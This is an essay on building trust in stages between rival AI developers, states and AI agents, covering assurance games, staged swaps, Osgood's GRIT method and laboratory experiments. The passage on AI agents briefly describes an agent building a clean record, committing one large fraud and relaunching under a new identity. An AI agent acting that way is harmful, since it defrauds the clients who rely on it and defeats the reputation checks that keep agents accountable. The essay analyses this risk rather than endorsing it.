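# Building trust step by step between rival AI developers, states and AI agents

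## What is step-by-step trust building, and what problem does it address?

Step-by-step trust building is a way for rivals to reach an agreement when neither can rely on the other's word. They split one large, risky exchange into a series of smaller ones, and each side takes its next step only if the other honoured the last. For example, a client might pay a builder for the foundations before either commits to the walls. Arms negotiators have tried versions of this approach, and it may be useful to the companies and governments competing to build advanced AI.

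Two such companies might each believe that the technology is moving faster than anyone can make it safe, and each might be willing to slow down if it were sure that the other would too. Neither wants to slow down alone, because the other would then take its customers and its lead. Neither can check whether the other is keeping a promise to hold back, because a company could continue training in its own data centres without outsiders seeing anything unusual. So both continue, each treating the other's progress as a reason not to stop.

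The case resembles real events. In September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In theory any of them could have slowed down earlier, but competition is a large part of why they had not. It is also a large part of why the proposals on offer depend on the companies acting together, as ABC News noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

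### Trust, verification and enforcement

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the political scientist Andrew Kydd's definition of trust as the probability one side puts on the other being "benign", meaning that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which is partly a feeling. A decision about whether to slow down depends on a closely related probability, that the other side will in fact reciprocate. A company that puts this at 0.7 need not like its rival, but it thinks that seven times in ten the rival would respond to a slowdown by slowing down too.

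Some scholars object to treating trust as a probability. The economist Oliver Williamson called "calculative trust" a contradiction in terms, because if people are only working out odds, the word "trust" adds nothing. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, accept this but argue that the number rests on a whole set of beliefs about the other party's competence, motives and character. In their example, an anxious father who wonders whether his daughter is safe with a schoolmate asks what sort of boy he is, not for a probability. That seems right, and it matters in practice. One company might put its trust in a rival at 0.4 because it thinks the rival means to cheat, and another might do so because it thinks the rival's managers could not hold their own investors to a promise. These problems need different remedies, even though the number is the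 same. The number is still enough for deciding whether to cooperate today.

Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or computation, that a party is keeping a commitment. Enforcement means penalizing a breach. Verification, enforcement and trust can each exist without the others, though people often confuse them. For example, a government may photograph a forbidden missile site from orbit but be unable to act on it, and a contract may set a severe penalty for a breach that nobody could detect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that AI companies take in embedded evaluators (independent outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. The evaluators would check and report, and someone else would have to punish violators.

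### Two games that look alike

In game theory terms, each company chooses between slowing down (cooperating) and racing (defecting) without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows the value of each outcome to company A, and company B's values mirror them.

| Outcome | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| A races while B slows down | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
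| A slows down while B races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, which many writers call a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate, but only if it expects the other to cooperate too. How strong must that expectation be? Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will slow down. Then A can expect:

- from slowing down: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p
- from racing: 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Slowing down is at least as good for A as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. At 70 per cent, A expects 2.8 from slowing down and 2.7 from racing, so it slows down. At 60 per cent, it expects 2.4 from slowing down and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it wants the same outcome and still thinks B will probably cooperate. The two-thirds threshold depends on these particular payoffs, but in other cases too, a willing party needs some minimum level of trust, which can be well above 50 per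 cent.

Two willing parties can therefore end up racing each other. Suppose that A puts the chance that B would prefer a joint slowdown at 80 per cent, which is well above the threshold. But B must also decide whether to trust A, and A thinks there is only a 75 per cent chance that a willing B trusts A enough to slow down. A's estimate of the chance that B slows down is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, which is below the threshold, so A races. Joint slowdown and joint racing are both stable, because neither party gains by switching alone.

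If the payoff for racing against a rival that has slowed down rises from 3 to 5, racing brings 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, while slowing down still brings 4p. Racing now brings more whatever the value of p, so even a company certain that its rival will slow down would race, for 5 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. More trust would not change the company's choice, at least in a single exchange.

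Enforcement, by contrast, changes the payoffs themselves. If a company that races while its rival holds back loses 2 in penalties, its payoff falls from 5 to 3, which restores the assurance game and its two-thirds threshold. If only half of violations are detected, the penalty must be 4 to have the same effect, so weak verification weakens enforcement. Kydd writes in *International Relations Theory* that states can promise each other only what they want to do anyway or what they can enforce on one another by threatening punishment. The first kind of promise belongs to the assurance game and the second to the prisoner's dilemma.

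### Why it is hard to tell which game a rival is playing

The table's two columns differ only in a rival's private estimate of what it would gain by getting ahead alone. Outsiders see only what the rival does, and a would-be exploiter and a willing company that puts its trust in the others at 60 per cent both race. Asking them helps little, because both have reason to say they would gladly slow down if everyone did. The willing company would say so because it is true, and the exploiter because it profits when others believe it.

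Amodei's call for slower development met this doubt. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want a slowdown because it is worried or because a slowdown would suit the leader, and readers can't tell which from the proposal itself.

Writers on AI disagree about which game-theoretic model fits the AI race. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the opponent does. The paper rejects that assumption, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between the United States and China to superintelligence is an assurance game (their term is "trust dilemma"). They reason that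 both states would prefer that neither build superintelligence if there is a non-negligible chance that building it would provoke a war, or that the system would escape control or upset the political order of the country that built it.

Which game a government is in depends on how large the "non-negligible" chance of losing control is. Suppose a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 5 if the system stays under control and at −5 if it does not, with the other payoffs unchanged. If it puts the chance of losing control at 20 per cent, winning alone is worth 3 on average, less than the 4 from joint restraint, and the government is in an assurance game. At 5 per cent, winning alone is worth 4.5, more than joint restraint, and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments with identical aims could therefore be playing different games because their scientists gave them different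 estimates. Knowing which game a rival is playing would require knowing how dangerous it privately thinks the technology is, as well as what it wants.

Even rivals who agree about the danger might not slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the table, that fear lowers the payoff for slowing down alone. If that payoff is −4 instead of 0, the game is still an assurance game, but the trust it requires rises from two thirds to six sevenths, or about 86 per cent, a level few rivals have reached.

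International relations scholars have argued over the same difficulty for decades. Offensive realists hold that states can hardly ever be confident of each other's intentions and so must plan for the worst, which in effect means setting p at zero. Their opponents reply that a state's actions give evidence of its intentions. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) used a formal model to show that trustworthy players can reassure each other through costly signals, provided that they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Such a signal is better evidence than a speech because an exploiter would lose too much by faking it.

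Yoder and Haynes tested that model in a laboratory with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random and gave each one the payoffs of either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Players knew their own payoffs, but only the odds on their partner's. Each pair played two rounds, so players could learn from the first before playing the second. In the second round, a willing player (one with assurance-game payoffs) earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting a partner, 33 cents if both defected and nothing if exploited. At those payoffs, a willing player needed at least an even chance that their partner was also willing for cooperation to be worthwhile. Cooperation in the first round did raise trust. Yet when players began with a one-in-three chance that their partner was willing, pairs in which both were willing still ended in conflict 60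 to 80 per cent of the time, even at the first-round stakes where the theory predicted the best results. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for heads of government, but the experimenters deliberately designed the game to favour cooperation, an advantage that real rivals lack.

### Three kinds of rival

This problem is smaller for companies in one country, because they share a legal system. A court can enforce a contract between them and a regulator can demand their records, which provides some of the enforcement they need to escape the prisoner's dilemma. But antitrust rules can also hinder cooperation by restricting what competitors may agree to. Amodei describes some useful forms of coordination on pace as "legally challenging" without government support. ABC News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a different view, saying the company did not need to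 wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

States have no authority above them, so no court could hold Russia or the United States to its arms control promises. In *No Losers*, a paper on the future of nuclear arms control, Perkovich writes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to walk out of them. Russia deployed a missile that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons forbade, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences while Russia was complying with it. Perkovich argues that restraint in arms can itself improve relations, whereas Cold War critics said that arms control is possible only when relations are so good that nobody needs it. If the critics were entirely right, real enemies would have no hope of building trust in steps. Perkovich recommends starting with overtures "in word and deed" that test what an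 adversary intends.

The third kind of rival is an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by negotiating a price or hiring another program to do part of a job. Human traders guard their reputations because a good name is slow to build and hard to replace, but an AI agent's operator can copy it, reset it or relaunch it under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how an agent, or whoever controls it, can build up a good record, use it to commit one large fraud and return under a new identity. Where new identities are easy to get, the fear of a bad reputation may not restrain anyone. The victim may not remember the fraud either, since most agent systems treat every interaction as if it were the first, according to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025). *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also distinguishes an agent's public reputation from the level of assurance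 that a particular client requires for a particular task, so even an agent with an honest, spotless record on small tasks may fall short for a large one.

Rivals of all three kinds can use the same few methods to build trust or to manage with less of it. With reciprocal concessions, one side takes a limited step that requires a sacrifice, then waits for the other to match it before going further. With staged payment or escrow, the buyer either pays in instalments as the work progresses or gives the money to a third party, which holds it until the supplier delivers. With graduated inspection, each side lets the other inspect a little at first, and more once the earlier visits have gone well.

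## Why can many small exchanges succeed where one large exchange fails?

Reciprocal concessions, staged payments and graduated inspections all break a large exchange into parts. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling used an example of two donors to explain why this might help. Each is willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does too. Whoever pays second could keep the money instead, and because both can see that, they may never reach an agreement. But if they divide the million into small contributions and take turns, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one contribution, and stop as soon as the other does.

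Dividing the money limits what a donor could gain by cheating at any one moment, and it also gives each donor evidence about the other. The limit would help even if the donors understood each other's motives perfectly.

### A swap in ten parts

Suppose two rivals can each give the other something worth 100 to the recipient, at a loss of 60 to the giver. An honest swap leaves each of them 40 better off. But a side that takes what the other gives and hands over nothing avoids the loss of 60, and no court will enforce the deal. It will be honest only if cheating would make it lose at least 60 in some other way. The obvious thing it could lose is future dealings with the other side. For a single swap, those dealings must therefore be worth at least 60 to each side, which is one and a half times the 40 it gains from the swap.

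Suppose the two sides divide the exchange into ten equal, simultaneous swaps. In each one, a side gives up 6 and receives 10, and anyone who cheats gets nothing more. Cheating at the last swap saves only 6, so a relationship worth 6 is enough to deter it. Cheating earlier is less attractive, because it saves the same 6 but forfeits the gains from later swaps as well as the relationship. At the first swap, those gains are 4 on each of the nine remaining swaps, or 36 in total. With n equal swaps, the relationship has to be worth at least 60/n.

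Splitting the exchange also leaves the victim better off. Someone cheated in a single swap loses 60, while someone cheated at the last of ten swaps has given up 60 but received 90, a gain of 30.

This depends on each side noticing a breach before it makes the next swap. If it takes two more swaps to notice, a rival can cheat on the last three and save 18, so the relationship has to be worth 18. The goods must also come in pieces that are useful by themselves. That is difficult with a password, for example, though there are protocols for releasing secrets bit by bit.

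### Unravelling from the last step

If the two sides will have no dealings after the tenth swap, cheating on that swap saves 6 and loses nothing, so both cheat. Both know this at the ninth swap, so they have no honest tenth swap to protect and cheat there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth swap, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it means that ten swaps, or even a thousand, fail as completely as one. Smaller steps reduce the outside value that the exchange needs, but never to zero.

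In games with a fixed number of rounds, people do not immediately work backwards from the last round and defect from the start. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that players learn to cooperate conditionally at the beginning and to defect towards the end. With experience, they began defecting earlier, though cooperation could take a long time to unravel fully. This is only partly reassuring for rival states or companies, because they employ people to think several moves ahead.

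One remedy is to leave the end uncertain. Suppose that after each swap there is a probability q of another one, with no fixed limit. Cheating still saves 6, and the future gains it forfeits are worth, on average:

- 4q + 4q² + 4q³ + … = 4q / (1 − q)

That is at least 6 when q is at least 0.6. At q = 0.9 the cheat would forfeit 36, so honesty is clearly better. But some exchanges have an end that everyone can see, such as the destruction of a fixed stock of missiles. Cooperation also depends on what each side believes q to be, so if two companies come to think that their race is nearly over, cooperation could collapse well before the race ends.

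The rivals could also leave other business unfinished, so that each has something to lose by cheating. Schelling thought that many agreements are enforceable only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. He suggested that adversaries hoping for a large settlement should keep some minor issues open for negotiation. He warned that if East and West ever settled everything except the final disposition of territory and armaments, they might find it hard even to begin talking about that. Two rivals who settled everything in one large bargain would have the same problem, because no future business would remain to deter cheating on the last step.

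When the relationship is not valuable enough to deter cheating, a third party can supply the missing incentive. Each side could deposit a bond of 6 with the third party and lose it by cheating. A single swap would require a bond of 60, so dividing the exchange also makes the necessary bond ten times smaller. Schelling pointed out that being open to lawsuits helps a company for the same reason, since otherwise it could hardly borrow or sign a contract. He also noted that rulers once exchanged hostages. But the third party must be able to tell whether a side has kept its promise, and sometimes nobody can. The parties may then have to base the bargain on something observable, as employers do when they pay a salesman by sales instead of effort.

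### Shrinking steps and irreversible ones

Equal steps are inefficient. At the first swap, 36 of future gains help to keep both sides honest, which is far more than is needed, but at the tenth no future gains remain. It would be better to exchange more at the beginning and very little at the end. If each of ten steps is 40 per cent smaller than the one before, the amounts fall from about 24 to about 0.24. At every step, the amount a cheat could save then exactly equals what it would lose afterwards.

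| Plan | Cost of first step | Cost of last step | Relationship must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swap | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ten equal swaps | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten shrinking swaps | 24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A relationship worth 0.24 is a low requirement, and a little embarrassment might be enough to meet it. But if the relationship is worth nothing, cooperation over a fixed number of shrinking steps still unravels.

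Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, also derived shrinking steps, but from a different model, in which two players can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. Disarmament is one of their examples, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. Irreversibility stops a partner from backsliding, but it also takes away the usual punishment, because a victim cannot take back what it has already given and can only refuse to give more. If both sides went straight to full cooperation, they would have nothing left to withhold, so they have to increase cooperation gradually and always keep something in reserve.

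In the simplest version of their model, costs and benefits are proportional to the size of the step and there is no last step. Under the best plan, each step is a fixed fraction of the one before:

- fraction = cost / (benefit × δ)

Here δ is the value today of a gain at the next step, as a share of the value of the same gain made now. With a cost of 60, a benefit of 100 and no discounting, the fraction is 0.6, and the steps cost 24, 14.4, 8.64 and so on, adding up to 60. If δ is 0.9, the fraction rises to two thirds and the first step falls to 20, so the rivals go more slowly. If δ is 0.6 or less, they cannot cooperate at all. Long gaps between steps lower δ, which is a reason to keep the gaps short.

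Gradual cooperation achieves less when each step is harder than the last. In one example, the cost of cooperating rises with the square of its level while the benefit rises in proportion, and the best joint level is 1. With δ at 0.8, the players start at 0.4 and move gradually towards 0.8 but never pass it. They fall short of 1 because, near the best level, another joint step brings hardly any net gain, while a player who skips their share still saves a real cost. Lockwood and Thomas also give an example in which much of the benefit arrives only on completion, and the players never finish, however patient they are. This method would therefore be poorly suited to an arms ban that protected nobody until the last warhead was gone.

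Being able to undo some cooperation is useful. Lockwood and Thomas report that letting players reduce their cooperation slightly makes cheating more profitable but also makes punishment harsher, and that for small reductions the harsher punishment matters more. This seems to favour starting with steps that both sides could undo at some expense, such as putting equipment in sealed storage before scrapping it.

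Irreversible investment can also help, if it loses its value when the relationship ends. Chisik (1998) modelled trade agreements between countries that gradually specialize and build up capital suited to trading with each other. The countries lose more by breaking the agreement as that capital accumulates, so cooperation starts slowly and deepens. Each step changes the value of the next, even if neither country learns anything new about the other's motives.

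### Small steps as a test of character

Steps that shrink over time put the largest risk first. That makes sense if both sides know each other's payoffs, but it is a poor way to deal with a stranger. Schelling recommended negotiating minor items for "practice" before a major one, so that each party can show that it understands the long-term value of good faith. However, a party that lacks this understanding can also act in good faith on the minor items.

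Kydd's model of reassurance, in which trustworthy players reveal themselves through costly signals, deals with this by setting limits on the size of the opening concession. It must be too costly for an untrustworthy player to fake, yet cheap enough for a trustworthy one to risk. The two AI companies deciding whether to slow down can show how narrow that range may be. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that each is willing, meaning that it has the payoffs of an assurance game, and a 60 per cent chance that it is an exploiter with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A single decision would fail, because a willing company needs to be two-thirds sure of the other. So they hold a trial slowdown first, with stakes 80 per cent as large as the real one, and a willing company goes on to the real one only if both kept to the trial. If willing companies keep to the trial and exploiters race, the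 expected payoffs over both rounds are:

| | Keeps to the trial | Races during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Willing company | 4.08 | 3.92 |
| Exploiter | 4.48 | 4.56 |

A willing company does better by keeping to the trial, and an exploiter does better by racing at once, so each company's choice reveals which kind it is. Two willing companies can then slow down together, even though they started well below the two-thirds threshold. Both racing throughout is also stable, so the trial makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The trial works because, although either kind of company would lose the same amount if its rival failed to reciprocate, an exploiter that keeps to the trial also gives up the chance to exploit its rival during it.

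In this example, the trial works only if its stakes are between 75 and 100 per cent of the real ones, so even the first step is large. Below 75 per cent, the exploiter would rather fake good behaviour in the trial and cheat later. Above 100 per cent, the willing company does not dare to take part. If the chance that a rival is willing is below two in seven, or about 29 per cent, no size of trial works.

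Experiments roughly support this. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice, with the total stakes fixed but divided differently between the two rounds. Players earned most when the first round carried between a third and two fifths of the total. Andreoni and Samuelson warn that low opening stakes make cooperating less risky but also more attractive as a trick, so people have reason to suspect anyone who cooperates early. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, although many pairs willing to cooperate still ended in conflict.

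Sometimes one side doubts the other's competence rather than its honesty. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, modelled buyers who place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to find out whether it could manage a large project. Deception is less of a worry here, because an incapable supplier cannot choose to pass the test. But a small order may be easier to fill than a large one, so a supplier that passes may still fail at the large project.

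### The patient cheat

A clever cheat would cooperate in the small exchanges and cheat only when a large one came. This is a serious problem when the stakes grow, as they usually do when strangers are getting to know each other. With ten equal swaps, cheating saves 6 whenever it happens, and a victim cheated in the last swap is still 30 ahead. If the swaps shrink, waiting reduces the gain from cheating.

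The economist Joel Watson modelled this case in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), where partners jointly set the stakes of their relationship while each is unsure of the other. According to *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022), that paper and a 2002 sequel showed that partners who would both gain from lasting cooperation can always achieve it by starting small enough, no matter how unlikely each thinks it is that the other would gain too. This probability has no minimum like the two in seven above, because a long sequence can begin with tiny stakes and raise them slowly enough to tempt cheats to reveal themselves.

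Hua and Watson model how slowly the stakes should rise. In each period, a principal chooses the size of a project and an agent either cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the project's size. Betrayal ends the relationship, and the agent gains and the principal loses in proportion to that size. Only the agent knows how much it would gain by betraying.

Suppose the future loses 10 per cent of its value each period. Cooperating for ever at constant stakes is then worth about ten periods' gains today, so any agent that would gain more than that from betrayal will betray eventually. Consider one that would gain 30 periods' worth. If it waits one more period, it earns 1 from cooperating but loses 3 because its prize comes later. It will wait only if growth in the stakes makes up the missing 2, which means growth of 2/30, or about 6.7 per cent a period. In general, with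 r for the discount rate and x for the gain from betrayal, the agent is indifferent between striking and waiting when the growth rate is:

- growth = r − 1/x

An agent that intends to betray the principal will behave well and wait if the stakes rise faster than a threshold rate. If they rise more slowly, it will betray the principal now, while the damage is small. The greediest agents lose the most by waiting, so they betray first. The stakes must grow more slowly to make the remaining agents act early (3.3 per cent for an agent that would gain 15 periods' worth), so the principal has to slow the growth as the partnership goes on.

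Such a plan is hard to stick to. Hua and Watson give one equilibrium in which every cheat strikes in the first period, so the principal knows that a partner who remains is honest. She would then want to go straight to full stakes. But if cheats expected her to do that, they would behave well for one period and wait for the jump. In another equilibrium of the same game, no cheat strikes until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30. When Hua and Watson rule out plans that the principal would want to revise along the way, and make the periods very short, only one plan remains. Its stakes start at a positive level and rise gradually, with cheats dropping out along the way. Real rivals will also be tempted to skip ahead after a run of early successes, and a patient cheat can wait for them to do so.

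On that path the opening stake, as a share of the full stake, depends on the share of honest partners, q, and on the number of periods' gains that a betrayal would cost the victim, c:

- opening stake = q^(1 + rc)

If a third of partners are honest and a betrayal loses the principal one period's gains, she can start at about 30 per cent of full stakes. If a betrayal loses her twenty periods' gains, she has to start at about 4 per cent. In one example with the same share of honest partners, the formulas give stakes of about half their full size after ten periods, but full size only after 83. Starting small lets honest rivals cooperate under almost any initial distrust, but they may not have enough time to reach full stakes.

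The partners in Watson's model never reach an end, so their stakes can rise to the maximum and stay there. But in a sequence with a known end, rising stakes would put the largest step last, when the partners have the least future cooperation to lose by cheating. Rivals who doubt each other and face a fixed end would probably need steps that grow at first and then shrink. None of these models covers that combined case.

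A rival can also cheat a little at every step. In the ten-part swap, quietly withholding 1 from each contribution saves it 10 in total, more than the 6 it would save by openly cheating at the end. It gets away with this if its partner's only response is to end the deal, which seems excessive for a shortfall of 1. Schelling saw that a series of small breaches can go unpunished when retaliation comes only "in the large economy size". His solution was to make the penalties small too. A donor's threat to cut off all foreign aid over a minor misuse of funds is hard to believe, but a threat to reduce the aid slightly each time is credible, and the donor can prove it without losing much. In the swap, the partner could reduce its own next contribution by 1.

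Watson's growth rule also assumes that the gain from betrayal rises in proportion to the stakes, which may not hold for weapons or advanced AI. Some steps could allow a breakout, in which one side moves from compliance to a decisive advantage before the other can respond. Suppose the next step would double a cheat's gain from 30 periods' worth to 60 at the same stakes. To make the cheat betray now rather than wait, the rivals would have to cut the stakes by nearly half just when they had planned to raise them. If the step would let one side win outright, no cut would be deep enough, and the rivals would need a way to stop each other from taking it.

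## How is a chain of one-sided concessions meant to work, and does it work in experiments?

A swap in ten parts can begin only after both sides agree to it. Enemies may fail to agree, because each would rather wait for the other to move first. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start without an agreement. One side makes a series of unilateral concessions, giving things up without a bargain, and invites the other side to match them. Osgood called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. He thought of it as an arms race in reverse, in which each side would answer reassurance with reassurance instead of threat with threat.

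### Osgood's rules

Osgood wrote a set of rules for the side that moves first, and Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted six of them. The main ones tell that side to:

- Announce each step publicly before taking it, and explain that it belongs to a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Otherwise the rival may mistake it for weakness or an accident.
- Carry out each step on schedule, and continue the series for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.
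- Invite the rival to reciprocate in some form, without demanding it.
- Make each step easy for the rival to check.
- Vary the field and the place, for example by mixing scientific, cultural and economic steps with military ones.
- Keep the ability to retaliate, so that the rival cannot gain much by attacking.
- Begin with small risks, and take larger ones only as the rival reciprocates.

Osgood also insisted on sincerity, because he expected both allies and enemies to see through propaganda. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) lists examples of suitable steps, including withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

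The first mover can follow both rules, continuing whatever the rival does and adjusting to the rival's response, if the response affects only the size of the steps. Suppose the first mover gives up 1 unit in the first step, and each later step is 50% larger than the one before if the rival has reciprocated, but the same size if it has not. If the rival never reciprocates, the first mover gives up 10 units over ten steps. If the rival reciprocates every time, the first mover gives up about 38 units in the tenth step alone, but by then the rival has reciprocated nine times. A rival that plans to cheat later could also reciprocate nine times, which is one reason to keep the ability to retaliate.

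### GRIT and tit-for-tat

The best-known alternative is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. It works well between players who start on good terms. But if two suspicious players begin by defecting and then copy each other, they will defect for ever. Companies or states that have been racing for years may be in this position even if both would prefer to stop. In the assurance game between two AI companies, each would get 2 per round while both kept racing, when each could get 4 if both slowed down.

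A single friendly gesture would not get them to slow down together. If company A slows down once and then goes back to copying, B copies A in the next round and slows down, but A copies B's earlier move and races. They keep taking turns, one slowing down while the other races, and average 1.5 each, which is worse than racing together. If A slows down twice in a row, both are slowing down by the second round and they stay there. A loses 2 in the first round and gains 2 in every later one. This is a good argument for Osgood's rule about continuing without a response, because A has to slow down the second time before it has seen B respond.

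The same persistence hurts A if B is an exploiter with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each gesture then lowers A's payoff by 2 and raises B's by 3, and A's losses add up for as long as it continues. Tit-for-tat would lose to such a rival only once. The two methods can also be combined. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between states. The laboratory and international evidence both favoured reciprocating in general and using unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition.

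### Testing the announcement and the retaliation

To test GRIT, psychologists usually had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a simulated partner, so they could control its moves. In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) sorted 87 players into cooperators and competitors before they played 30 rounds. The partner cooperated in half of the first ten rounds. In the next ten it used GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation, and in the last ten it always cooperated. Both kinds of player responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

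Constant cooperation surprisingly failed, even though no strategy could have been more generous. One likely reason is that a partner who cooperates without explanation can look foolish or easy to exploit. The competitors also rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did, so they needed an explanation more. However, ten rounds is a short trial for tit-for-tat, because players need time to learn that it rewards cooperation as well as punishing defection.

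Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, tested the announcement separately. Their 48 players faced a partner that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and all the time in the last ten. After round ten, some players received a handwritten note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a GRIT note, in which the partner said it would cooperate because that was how both could earn the most. The rest received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the GRIT note increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the partner was easiest to exploit. The conditional note leaves the reader to take the first risk, which a suspicious rival does not want to do.

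The evidence on retaliation is weaker. In one experiment, the simulated opponent answered players' penalties with varying amounts of retaliation, then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. Players who had faced retaliation equal to their penalties cooperated more at first than those who had faced a different amount, but the difference soon faded. An opponent that had never retaliated was not significantly less effective. In another experiment, with 120 players, adding tit-for-tat to GRIT had no advantage. But Osgood's rule concerns the ability to retaliate, which might deter a rival even if nobody used it. Neither experiment isolated the effect of that ability.

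All these partners followed a script, whereas real people may lose patience or change their minds. In a doctoral thesis on games between real players, Santa Barbara (1972) found that pairs who reached a high level of cooperation used a "cautious trust" strategy, which combined cooperative signals with firmness. This fits Osgood's advice, but the players chose their own strategies, so pairs who were already more cooperative may simply have been more likely to choose this one.

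### Testing small steps

A standard prisoner's dilemma only lets players cooperate or defect, so it cannot show whether small steps work better than large ones. *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment in which students could choose how much to contribute to a group. In each of ten rounds, five players received 50 tokens each and had 90 seconds to move any number of them into a group account. Every token there paid a third of its value to each of the five. A player who added a token alone lost two thirds of a token, but if all five added one, each gained two thirds.

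In some groups, players could raise their contributions during a round but not lower them. In others they could do both, so a large early contribution did not commit them to anything. The experiment, with 50 students, found no significant difference in average contributions between the two kinds of group. But over the ten rounds, contributions stayed fairly stable in groups where players could not lower them and declined in groups where they could.

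In a further experiment with 100 students, some players saw only the highest contribution in their group and others saw only the lowest. Cooperation grew over time only when players saw the lowest contribution and could not withdraw their own. Three of the five groups in that condition ended up contributing between 60 and 100 per cent of their tokens. Their members usually stayed about one token above the lowest contribution, so each was making small unilateral concessions and waiting for the others to catch up.

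In the other two groups, contributions fell to less than 10 per cent. In one of them, a player contributed nothing in seven of the ten rounds and explained afterwards that this was the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others did. The others could see that the lowest contribution was zero, so they stopped too. Three successes in five groups is thin evidence, but the failures point to a danger for any scheme with several members. If everyone waits for the slowest, one holdout can stop them all. In *Real Time Public Goods in Japan*, Ishii and Kurzban repeated the work with Japanese players, who behaved much like the Americans apart from one important difference that seemed to be cultural.

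Steps may not have to be irreversible. In *Revocable commitments to public goods provision under the real‐time protocol of play*, Goren (2004) found that people contributed considerably more when they could act in real time than when they all chose at once, even though they could withdraw their contributions at any moment. However, the good in that game was all-or-nothing, so a player whose contribution completed it may gain by contributing, which is not true in Kurzban's game.

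Talking may also matter more than the ability to move in small steps. In *Continuous time and communication in a public-goods experiment*, Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014) found that letting players adjust their contributions continuously had only a small effect, but when players could also chat, the median player contributed everything. Similarly, in the experiments on GRIT notes, an explanation changed how players responded to the same behaviour.

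### Adding members slowly

Rivals can also start small by limiting how many of them take part. Weber tested this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) with an assurance game in which each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and the lowest choice limited what everyone earned. If all chose 7, each earned 90 cents. Anyone who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents, but choosing 1 guaranteed 30 cents.

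Pairs usually coordinate on 7, but large groups almost never do. In all five of Weber's groups that started with twelve players, the lowest choice fell to 1. He started other groups with two players and added newcomers, almost always one at a time. In nine of these groups, the newcomers knew the earlier results. Five of the nine kept the lowest choice at 3 or above for at least two rounds after reaching twelve members, and three of those five held it at 7. In three groups whose newcomers did not know the results, the lowest choice fell to 1 before the group had more than eight members. The samples are small, and if each group counts as one observation, the difference between the informed groups and those that started large is only weakly significant.

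The people in charge may also move too fast. In a related experiment, Weber let four managers decide how fast their groups would grow, and all four expanded too quickly at first. Two started again more slowly and reached twelve members with the lowest choice at 6 or 7. None of these players could gain by letting the others down, so the results apply to rivals who fear each other, not to rivals who want to exploit each other.

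### When small steps cost more than they save

Most of these experiments tested whether gradual cooperation works better than a failed attempt at full cooperation. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) tested whether people do better when they can't take small steps. In 48 sessions with 684 students, a sender chose whether to trust a receiver, who could then return the trust or betray it. In the gradual game, the sender could offer low, medium or high trust. In the all-or-nothing game, the only choices were high trust and none.

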